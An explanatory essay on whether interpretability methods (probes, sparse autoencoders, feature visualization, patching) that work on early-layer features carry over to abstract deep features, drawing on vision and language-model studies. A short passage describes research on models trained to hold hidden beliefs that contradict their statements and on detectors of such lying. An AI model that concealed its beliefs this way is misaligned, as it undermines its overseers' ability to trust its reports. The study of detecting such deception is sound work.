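# Do interpretability methods tested on features near the input still work on abstract features deep in a network?

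## Layers, features and what it means to check a method

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network stand for. A network reaches its output through many intermediate calculations that nobody wrote by hand, and an interpretability method turns some of them into a description a person can use, such as "this unit detects vertical edges" or "this pattern of activity marks a false statement". These descriptions can be wrong. Checking them is often easy near the input but mostly very hard in the middle of the network, where people most want descriptions, for example to find out whether a model is lying. Researchers therefore have to decide how far a method's success near the input is evidence that it also works in the middle.

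### Layers and activations

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using weights learned in training, applies a simple non-linear rule (often replacing negative numbers with zero) and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. It helps to treat them as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In an image network, each number is the output of one neuron, or unit.

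The first layer of an image network works directly on pixels. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a post on the image classifier GoogLeNet, describes how features tend to progress from edges to textures that the network builds from edges, then to patterns, and then to parts of objects.

Most language models use a different design, the transformer. Its input is a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token becomes a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Two kinds of component write to the stream: attention, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and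 the MLP, which works on each position separately. The vector at the word "Canada" therefore starts with information about only that word and its place in the row, but fifteen layers later it may hold information about the whole sentence.

### Features, and why single neurons are not enough

A feature is a property of the input that the activations track. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the vision network InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) propose that features correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along its direction. A single neuron is the special case where the direction lies along one axis.

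Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting a network takes more than putting one label on each neuron. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues could find no subtle property that the three share. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a researcher has to tell apart 25 possible connections from a single weight.

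The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced it in very small networks. When given five features that are active most of the time, a network with two dimensions stores only the two most important. As the features become rarer, it starts to store more of them. The features then interfere, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together. InceptionV1 seems to do something similar with cars. A middle layer has a neuron specifically for cars, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

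There is reason to expect more of this in the middle of a transformer. Elhage and Nanda's paper points out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers, which write to the residual stream, have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers, which read from it, have about as many. The paper says such activations are likely to be unusually hard to interpret.

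### The main methods

Feature visualization makes a picture of what a unit responds to. The procedure starts from random noise, uses derivatives to find the small change in each pixel that would make the unit fire more strongly, applies the change and repeats. Without constraints, the resulting picture is full of fine-grained patterns that activate the unit but never occur in photographs, so researchers add constraints such as a penalty on fine-grained noise or a random jitter between steps. *Feature Visualization* (2017), the article that Google's post announced, also warns that one picture may show only one side of a unit. For example, one unit's picture suggested the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure had to produce further pictures that differed from each other, they pointed to fur texture instead, and the photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the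 colour and texture of dog fur.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard linear form. Take the activation vector h at some layer, subtract the average over the training examples, and compute

p(true) = σ(w · h),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds the vector w, and w then counts as the "truth direction" of that layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also use a recipe that needs no optimization at all: average the activations for true statements, average them for false ones, and take the difference. A successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activations. Whether the network itself makes any use of it is a further question, and so is how much of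 the work the probe did on its own, which researchers try to measure with control tasks.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without any chosen property. It tries to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The d's are the directions in the dictionary and the z's say how strongly each one is present, with nearly all of them at zero for any given input. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual training objective as the average over many activations of

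‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The squared error pushes the sum to match the original, the second term pushes the z's towards zero, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The dictionary is much larger than the layer because it is meant to undo superposition. For one middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions. No term in the objective measures meaning. Researchers hope that directions which give short, accurate sums will turn out to be the network's own features. Real activations come with no list of true features to compare them with, so researchers use random baselines, where part of the SAE stays at random values.

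Activation patching tests what part of a network does by replacing its activation in one run with its activation from another. Marks and Tegmark give a language model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, in a prompt that leads it to answer TRUE or FALSE. They also run the prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and save every activation. Then they rerun the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one position and one layer with the saved one from the Toronto run. They run the rest of the network from there and record how far the model's prediction shifts from FALSE towards TRUE. A large shift means the activation carries something the answer depends on.

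Steering is a cruder method than patching. A researcher adds a direction to the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected from the direction's label. The rationale, given in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), is that if concepts are low-dimensional parts of the activations, changing those parts should express a different concept and so influence the output. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such an effect for directions meant to capture truth, and the effect grew as more of the direction was added. However, one direction that steered the model about as well as any other had failed the paper's tests of generalization.

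### Two features that anyone can check

A unit in the first layer of an image network may seem to detect edges at a certain angle. A short program can test this by drawing light-dark edges at every angle from 0 to 359 degrees, at different positions and contrasts, and plotting the unit's response against the angle. Visual neuroscientists have long made the same plot, called a tuning curve, for cells in the brain. If feature visualization of the unit has produced a picture of a vertical edge, the curve should peak at vertical.

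The first layer also allows a stricter check. Before the non-linear rule, the unit's response to a patch of pixels x is w · x, where w is the unit's list of weights. Among patches of the same overall strength, the one with the same pattern as w produces the largest response. We therefore know the right answer for feature visualization in advance and can compare a method's output with w printed as an image. It is widely accepted, as Olah and colleagues note, that the first layer of a vision network trained on natural images learns Gabor filters, which are small striped patches that respond to edges and lines.

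The language-model counterpart is even cleaner. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the residual stream before the first layer is exactly

x = e + p,

where e is the vector for the token and p is a learned vector for its position in the text, as Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, write it. There are about 50,000 token vectors and 1,024 position vectors, all of them stored in the model's files. That is the true dictionary, and exactly two of its entries are active at any position. (Many newer models handle position inside the attention step instead, which leaves the token vector alone.)

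Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained an SAE at every layer of the smallest GPT-2, including this starting point. There the SAE accounted for 99.15% of the variance in the activations but used an average of 12.24 directions per token, where the construction has two. (The post's summary gives about five.) The excess is weaker evidence against the SAE than it seems, because Bloom's dictionaries had roughly 25,000 entries, half the size of the vocabulary, and so could not hold a separate direction for every token. Token vectors may also share real parts, such as one for beginning with a space. These explanations can be checked because the right answer is known. At layer 9 the SAE used 71.10 directions per token and accounted for 92.05% of the variance, but nobody knows whether 71 is too many or too few, and Bloom remarks that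 it is unclear how many to expect. Part of the rise may come from the training recipe, which kept the same sparsity penalty at every layer while the activations grew larger, so the penalty did less to limit the number of directions at later layers.

The edge and the token meet the same three conditions. First, a few parameters generate all the relevant stimuli (an angle, a position and a contrast for the edge, or a token number and a position number for the token), so a researcher can try nearly all of them. Second, the path from the input is short enough to follow by hand. Third, researchers can check the method against an answer that everybody accepts, because it comes independently from geometry or a table of vectors.

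These conditions fade gradually with depth. One layer into GPT-2, the path from the input is still short, and Kamoda and colleagues could split the first layer's attention scores into six terms (token with token, position with position and so on) from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. In two attention heads, the token-with-token term for the fragment "iens" is largest when the earlier fragment is "sap", as in "sapiens". In vision models, curve detectors are a middle case, and further in, Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to a dog's head from any side. They suggest testing it by rendering a 3D model of a dog's head from different angles, but admit that such checks become "a lot of effort" for abstract features. Even rendering the head from every angle would not cover every breed, haircut or cartoon.

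### A feature that nobody can check in the same way

Unlike an edge, whose angle can be varied, the feature "this statement is false" has no simple property to adjust. Marks and Tegmark generate statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", which cover a tiny part of the false statements a person could make. Within each template, truth also correlates with other properties. In the city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe trained on those statements alone could score well by tracking likely text. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model rates "France" as the most probable country. Marks and Tegmark use this reversal, along with a set of non-factual texts with likely and unlikely endings, to distinguish truth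 from text probability.

Poulis and colleagues show that a probe can score well without detecting truth. They trained probes on plain city statements at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured AUROC, which is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one (0.5 is guessing). The probes were almost perfect from layer 4. On the same kind of statement with a "not" in it, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, so they ranked practically every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers the problem went away. The layer-4 probe was therefore not detecting truth, but this only became clear when it was tested on negated statements. Other kinds of statements might expose other confusions, and nobody can list them all. An edge detector in the first layer is easier to check, because testing it across the range of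 angles more or less establishes what it detects.

Probes seem to do better on this test in larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes carried over to negated statements on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, although it counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as carrying over. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, so there may be no single truth feature to find.

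The more serious gap is the lack of an independent answer to check a probe against. We can check in an atlas whether Chicago is in Canada, but not whether the activations at layer 15 represent that statement as false, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that even if language models have beliefs, the truth probes of the time were unlikely to measure them, for conceptual as well as practical reasons. One way to get an independent answer is to train models to have particular beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, used 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict their statements, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations, which had worked on models told to lie, did much worse on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning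 stayed fairly accurate, scoring 0.82 where guessing gives 0.5, but partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that show up in writing.

SAEs are hard to validate for the same reason. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) attribute the difficulty to the lack of ground truth, meaning an answer that doesn't depend on the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists more networks with known explanations among the field's needs.

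Features in the middle layers are hard to check because they are far from both the input and the output. Depth alone isn't the problem, since features in the last layers can be checked against the output. Marks and Tegmark patched activations in LLaMA-2-13B and found three groups that mattered. One group, over the name of the city, probably encodes the city. Another encodes the answer, which they checked by applying the network's own output step to these activations and getting "true", "True" and "TRUE" as the top tokens. They had no such test for the third group, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and could only hypothesize that it stores the statement's truth.

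### The argument from early features to deep ones

Call a feature early if the first layers represent it and the input alone defines it, like an edge or a token. Call it deep if the middle layers represent it and no simple rule reads it off the input. Trusting a method on deep features because it worked on early ones is an inference, which can go by the name of transfer. With its premises written out, it looks like this:

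1. On early features, where there is ground truth, the method gives right answers.
2. It does so because of certain facts about how the network encodes those features, for example that they are directions and that few are active at once.
3. The same facts hold in the middle layers.
4. So the method's answers about deep features are probably right too.

Premise 1 can be tested directly. Premise 2 is easy to overlook, but a method can also succeed near the input because the researcher already knew the answer and adjusted the settings until it appeared. Premise 3 is about the very layers where the ground truth is missing.

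Researchers who think the methods carry over accept premise 3 because, in their view, networks build deep features out of early ones in the same format, so the same tests apply but take more work. Others think success near the input is little evidence that a method works at depth. They argue that the early successes depended on simple stimuli, short paths and agreed answers, and that the way the network encodes features may itself change in deeper layers. A third group holds that a method is valid wherever its assumptions are true, whatever the depth, and that those assumptions need testing layer by layer. For an SAE, the assumption is that activations really are sums of a few fixed directions.

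## The view that the methods carry over to deep layers

Olah and colleagues at OpenAI make the fullest case that the methods carry over to deep layers in *Zoom In*. They collected as much evidence as they could about an easy feature, the curve, and argued that the same kinds of evidence are available for hard features.

Nearly everyone accepts that first-layer units detect edges, but many researchers doubt that deeper units detect ears or faces. Curve detectors fall just beyond what is agreed and are only a modest step up from edge filters, so a sceptic has to say what is wrong with that step. Curves are also easy to draw at any size and angle, and the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are only a few layers in, so a person can trace every connection back to the pixels. The researchers who studied them thought the work would be useful even if it failed to persuade sceptics, provided it showed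 more precisely where the two sides disagree. They expected it to take a week, but studying ten units took months.

### Seven arguments about curves

The ten units are in mixed3b, an early layer, and each prefers curves at a different angle. Much of the detailed testing was on one unit, 3b:379. *Zoom In* gives seven arguments that units like this one detect curves.

Feature visualization always produces a picture of a curve, even when the researchers set the procedure to produce varied pictures. Because the procedure works by raising the unit's activity, this result shows that curves cause the unit to fire and don't just accompany its firing.

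On photographs from the training set, 3b:379 fires in about 11% of cases and very rarely fires strongly. Nick Cammarata, a member of the group, took over 800 images from across the range of activations and sorted them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves more than 45 degrees off. Strong activations went with curves, while weak activations went with a more mixed set of images. Because strong firing is rare, the unit fired weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata called curves.

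To judge how much this matters, the group multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs, which gives that level's share of the unit's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55%. The group attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. When they checked which lower-layer units had made it fire, they found that many of the "unrelated" images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

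If a curve detector fires on an image that seems to have no curve, a researcher can reasonably decide that the image contains a faint arc after all, because anyone can measure the image to check. The same reasoning would be risky with a deep feature. If a unit that supposedly detects deception fires on an innocent-looking sentence, a researcher could decide that the sentence is subtly deceptive, but nobody could check that by measurement.

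The researchers drew curves so that they could set the angle and curvature exactly. The best drawings raised the curve units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour and brightness made little difference, and rounded shapes worked better than sharp angles. But barely visible changes in angle or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations.

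Joint tuning tests the ten units as a group. If we slowly rotate a photograph that activates one unit, that unit stops firing and the unit for the next angle starts. The ten units cover the full circle of angles, apart from a few gaps.

The remaining arguments use the weights. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to a full one at the same angle, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The full detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve point the right way all along the arc. Pieces pointing the opposite way reduce its response. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second mechanism that would make the detector fire for some other reason, although they don't understand the role of many small weights.

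Separate evidence comes from later layers, where units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the arrangement one would expect.

Finally, the group rebuilt the detector by hand. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, without copying them from the original. The resulting network has about 50,000 parameters. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares its curve units with the natural ones on drawn curves and finds that they respond in roughly the same way across a range of radii and angles. Unlike the originals, the hand-built units don't cope well with changes of colour and texture. This rebuild is probably the best of the seven arguments, because a mistaken account of the mechanism would be unlikely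 to yield a working detector. But it shows only that the mechanism is enough to detect curves. The original units may also do other things, and *Zoom In* accepts that they might fire for some rare second kind of image.

### From curves to dog heads

None of the seven arguments is specific to curves, and Olah and colleagues call them "a useful, general toolkit for testing our understanding of other features as well". They then apply them to two harder cases.

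High-low frequency detectors are units that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. Nobody had predicted them, so the researchers could not have been influenced by knowing the answer in advance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of them in mixed3a, the layer before the curve detectors. The weights show that they all draw on the same two groups of earlier units, one for fine texture and one for smooth, in different spatial arrangements. Of the twenty units in the next layer most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. Similar detectors appear in three other networks, always about 30% of the way through.

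This is good evidence that the toolkit works on unfamiliar features, but weaker evidence that it works in deep layers. The detectors are in an early layer, and two numbers (the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies) are enough to generate test images for them.

The dog head detector is deeper in the network. Its feature visualization has impossible geometry but clearly shows parts of dogs' heads, and the photographs that activate it also show dogs' heads. The network builds the detector through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Over three layers each pathway suppresses the other, and then units in a further layer respond to heads facing either way. The network could have learned a much cruder detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, and the group was surprised that it hadn't.

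*Zoom In* states that all seven arguments can be applied to high-low frequency detectors "with some tweaking", and is vaguer about the dog head. What the group actually reported is less than that:

| Argument | Curves | High-low frequency | Dog head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photographs from the training set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drawn or rendered images | Yes, varying angle and curvature | Yes, varying angle and frequency ratio | Proposed, using a 3D model |
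| Joint tuning of a family | Yes, by rotating photographs | With drawn patterns only | Not reported |
| How earlier layers build it | Yes | Yes | Yes, over four layers |
| How later layers use it | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Rebuilding it by hand | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |

Three kinds of evidence support the dog head detector, compared with seven for the curve detector. The dog head detector might have passed the missing tests, but they include the ones in which the researcher controls the input exactly.

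### Does error build up along the chain?

Olah and colleagues answer the objection that such tests take too much effort for abstract features by saying that the arguments from weights stay easy. Olah explains in the talk that we can read the first layer's weights directly because their inputs are pixels. Once we know what the first-layer units detect, we can read the weights into the second layer, and so on through the network. In principle, depth therefore adds more steps without making any of them harder.

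Labeling mistakes may accumulate from layer to layer. If each layer's labels are right with probability q when all the labels below are right, and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that every label is right after n layers is qⁿ. For ten layers, that is about 0.60 if q = 0.95 and about 0.35 if q = 0.9.

Real chains are more reliable than this, because researchers can catch mistakes. Feature visualization and photographs connect a deep unit directly to pixels, without relying on the labels in between. If someone had mistaken an eye detector for a button detector, the weights would suggest that the dog head unit detects buttons, but its pictures would show eyes. So errors build up only where the direct checks are too weak to expose them. The missing rows of the table matter here, because a picture and a set of photographs may not distinguish between two similar labels. Olah raises this problem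 for a unit called 4b:409, which fires for dogs' heads. It might be a snout detector that covers a large area, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization supports the head label, because the picture contains snout, eyes and fur in a sensible arrangement, but nobody checked this by testing the unit on drawings of heads without snouts.

The hand-built curve detector is the closest thing to a direct test of whether errors accumulate across layers. Its final units matched the natural ones, which would not have happened if small errors had multiplied over its five layers. But it covers only the layers nearest the input. Olah reports one relevant intervention deeper in the network, where removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This supports the label of that one unit, but not the labels of all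 the units between it and the input.

A bigger difficulty is that a smaller share of neurons was understood in the later layers. According to Olah, the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision, so the share in the remaining layers must have been below 30%. This may partly reflect where the group had spent its time. But reading a layer's weights requires understanding most of the units that feed into it, and even mixed3b, which contains the curve detectors, has units that are hard to describe. Polysemantic neurons add more ambiguity at every step. A path through four neurons with five meanings each has 5⁴ = 625 possible readings, compared with 25 for a single connection.

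By 2020, the layer-by-layer argument worked well for a few circuits but had stalled for most of the network. Its supporters needed evidence that abstract features could be understood in large numbers, and a way to work around polysemantic neurons.

### Abstract neurons in CLIP

The evidence about abstract features came from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons for people, emotions and regions of the world, among other things, in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side. A Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs of the costume, to drawings, and to an image of the word "spider". These features are about as abstract as any in a vision model. OpenAI described many of the classical techniques as "directly applicable to CLIP", and the main tools were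 again feature visualization and the images that activate a neuron most.

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the layer to see how common such neurons are. They judged 76% interpretable (margin of error 64% to 88%), 18% polysemantic with parts that made sense, and 6% uninterpretable so far. The interpretable share is much higher than one would guess from InceptionV1's unexplained neurons, although the standards probably differed. The CLIP judgements came from a preliminary look at images and words, whereas the curve units took months to study.

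The researchers examined one neuron, which responds to Donald Trump, more closely. They labelled about 650 images by hand across its range of activations, much as Cammarata had done with curves. More than 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. They also collected photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and measured the neuron's response to each. Mike Pence, Trump's vice-president, activated it too, but less strongly.

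The design of the test carried over, but the test could establish less. When a curve detector responds weakly to a curve that is 20 degrees off, the researcher can plot the response against the angle and see whether it falls as expected. No such scale exists for how closely Mike Pence is associated with Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues note that the response follows an informal intuition about this association, but a neuron with a slightly different meaning might follow the same intuition.

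Interventions gave some independent support. A "finance" neuron in CLIP responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The researchers correctly predicted from this that adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

The methods also failed in some cases. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron, or a combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city". The information may lie along some other direction or in a more complicated shape. Feature visualization was also hard to get working on the largest CLIP models, for reasons that remained unclear. And the layer studied is the last of its kind, close to the output, so the methods' success there is better evidence about abstract features than about the middle of a network.

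### Replacing neurons with learned directions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let researchers avoid working with polysemantic neurons. Those who thought the methods carried over to deep layers could still use them on the directions an SAE finds, instead of on individual neurons.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to the network's first five layers, where the results could be compared with earlier work. The SAE found directions that closely match the known curve neurons. It also found new curve features at angles missing from that family of neurons, and on drawn curves these features had the same kind of tuning curve as the known neurons. The training objective did not specify the missing angles, so finding them is a real success, and about as close to a test against a known answer as an SAE on a natural network can get.

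Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves at two very different angles. The SAE split it into two single-curve features, plus a leftover feature that still responded to both curves. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty. The leftover feature shrank and the single-curve features grew.

Choosing the penalty that gives the cleaner result is sensible, but it depends on having a good idea of the right answer. Researchers have this for curve features, which form a family covering different angles. They have no such family to check against in a deep layer, where a feature that responds to two things might be an artefact of a weak penalty or might be what the network really uses.

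InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into parallel branches that process patches of different sizes. Gorton trained on one branch at a time, assuming that each feature would be in the branch best suited to it. A later correction to the paper reported further experiments showing that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch where the curve detectors cluster. In preliminary results from mixed5b, near the end of the network, most features were more spread out. The correction does not invalidate the curve features, because the problem is what a single-branch SAE leaves out.

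Researchers at Anthropic had found interpretable features in a one-layer transformer language model, but it was unclear whether the technique would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that large models would behave differently and answered that "the proof is in the pudding".

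One test had to change. In the small model, researchers had concentrated on features tied to a definite set of tokens, such as Arabic script, and calculated how much more likely those tokens were when the feature was active. Templeton and colleagues say this "does not generalize to more abstract features". Instead they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text around each activation fitted the feature's description, on a scale from 0 to 3. It rated roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, and the strong activations fitted very well. But the researchers had chosen these features because they had straightforward descriptions, and the test now relied on a model's ratings instead of a calculation. They had more trouble testing the reverse, whether a feature fires whenever its concept is present, and they note that this gets harder as features become more abstract.

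Their best evidence comes from computer code, where abstract properties can have exact definitions. One feature fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and invalid inputs to functions. When the researchers set it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

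Another feature fires on functions that add. If a function called "bar" only calls another function, the feature fires on "bar" when the other function adds but not when it multiplies. No list of tokens could separate those cases. Forcing the feature on made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and explain that the function computes a sum.

We can check these features almost as reliably as curve features, because anyone can run the code. They are good evidence that the methods can work far from the input. Their support for the rest of the dictionary is less clear, because the paper also reports features for deception and power-seeking, and running code can't settle whether a given sentence is an example of either. Randomly chosen features did get better interpretability ratings than randomly chosen neurons, though later work with random baselines has made such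 comparisons look less impressive.

The results also complicate the argument that each layer can be explained by the one before. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations at this one layer, and nobody knows how much the remainder, up to 35%, matters to the layers above. Templeton and colleagues also believe that many features are spread across several layers. Working on the residual stream helps with the earlier layers, but a feature that later layers have yet to complete still can't be interpreted properly from the middle. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of features spread over layers in the vision network too. Such features are a problem for the argument because it works best when every layer holds finished features. Researchers now trace features across many layers of language models with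 attribution graphs, the current method closest to the circuit argument.

In vision, supporters of the approach have moved on to deeper layers. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) aim for features that researchers can test as well as describe, much as the OpenAI group did with curves. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE on the final feature stage of an aircraft classifier to see whether it could break the activations down into interpretable features.

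## The view that success near the input says little about depth

People who doubt that these methods work deep in a network can accept nearly everything the OpenAI group found about curves. They object that curves were a favourable case, because the methods could rely on simple test images and short paths from the pixels. Deeper in the network, where neither is available, the same methods may still produce answers that look just as convincing.

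### Units with no simple description

Some of the evidence for this view comes from the group itself, which sorted the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families using feature visualizations, photographs and the weights. The fifth of these layers, mixed3b, is followed by another seven blocks of layers. Many of its units can't be described simply in terms of lines, colours or textures, but aren't yet specific to any kind of object. Some seem to be early stages in detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things.

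Half-formed units pose a different problem from polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars has two clear meanings, but a half-formed unit may have none that a person could put into words. Most of the tests that worked on curves need a description to start from, because researchers can't draw the right stimuli for a unit without some idea of what it detects.

The group also compared its labels with those from Network Dissection, an automatic method that matches each unit to concepts people have marked in images. For many units in mixed3b that looked like curve or boundary detectors, the automatic label was an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. One unit correlated best with cats but appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. The researchers had good reason to doubt a "cat" label so near the input, but the same label would have looked plausible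 ten layers later.

This evidence doesn't show that neurons get steadily harder to describe with depth. The dog head detector is deeper than mixed3b and easier to describe than the neurons there, so the difficulty may be greatest where the network is partway between edges and objects. The group also spent only a few minutes on some neurons, and a unit that seems half-formed might turn out to be a mixture of features that an SAE can separate.

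### Maps that look right for the wrong reason

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an input image to show which pixels mattered for the network's answer. The simplest kind computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, which is how much the network's score S for a class would change if each pixel x changed slightly. People tended to judge these maps by eye, so if the network answered "bird" and the map outlined the bird, the map seemed right.

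In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random values, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputed the saliency maps at each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

Randomizing the network changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back to the pixels, gave practically the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together. The maps from two other methods changed partly. They still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of their values (whether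 a pixel counted for or against the answer) were scrambled almost at once.

In a second test, the group trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorize the labels. On a handwritten zero, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, although the shape no longer had any real connection to its label.

The maps that failed looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why this can happen in a tiny network with one random 3 × 3 filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch of sky, so the gradient is the same throughout. The pattern of active units changes at the border of a bird, so the map outlines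 the bird regardless of what the network has learned.

This matters for transfer because often the only test available for a deep feature is whether the result looks sensible. It is a weaker objection to the case for curve detectors, because saliency maps explain single answers, not what a unit represents, and several of the seven arguments about curves don't depend on how a picture looks. Both sides can also use the randomization test, since it needs no ground truth and works at any depth.

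Passing this test doesn't prove much, though. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a new image model's maps changed greatly under the test, and concludes that the maps show what the model sees. The result only establishes that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still be misleading.

Written labels for neurons need similar checks. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores for such labels stay the same after massive changes to the data recording which concepts appear in which inputs.

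### Following a visualization through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) looked for a comparable check on feature visualization. They reasoned that if a picture explains why a unit responds to photographs, the network should process the picture and the photographs similarly. For example, a good "cat" picture should activate the same paw and whisker units that photographs of cats activate.

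They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one class and the right answer is therefore known. For each class they made feature visualizations, ran them through the network and recorded the activations at every layer. Then they measured how similar these were to the activations for photographs of the same class, using rank correlation, which compares the order of the units from most to least active. To put the result on a meaningful scale, they also compared photographs with each other. In effect, the score at each layer is

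(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff),

where r_vis is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the network processes the picture of a cat as it would another photograph of a cat. A score of 0 means the picture is no closer to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza is.

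The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization may differ from photographs in fine detail, and therefore in the early layers, but they think the two should at least agree in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

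Every picture in the test was for a unit in the last layer, and the layers in the result are the ones the picture passed through on its way there, so the result doesn't show that visualization works worse for units in the middle. The measure is also crude, because it covers all the units in a layer, including many unrelated to the class. A picture crammed with dog heads has no grass, sofa or sky, so it could get a low score even if it activated all the units that matter for dogs. Still, a score near 0 halfway through the network is worse than most users of these pictures would have guessed.

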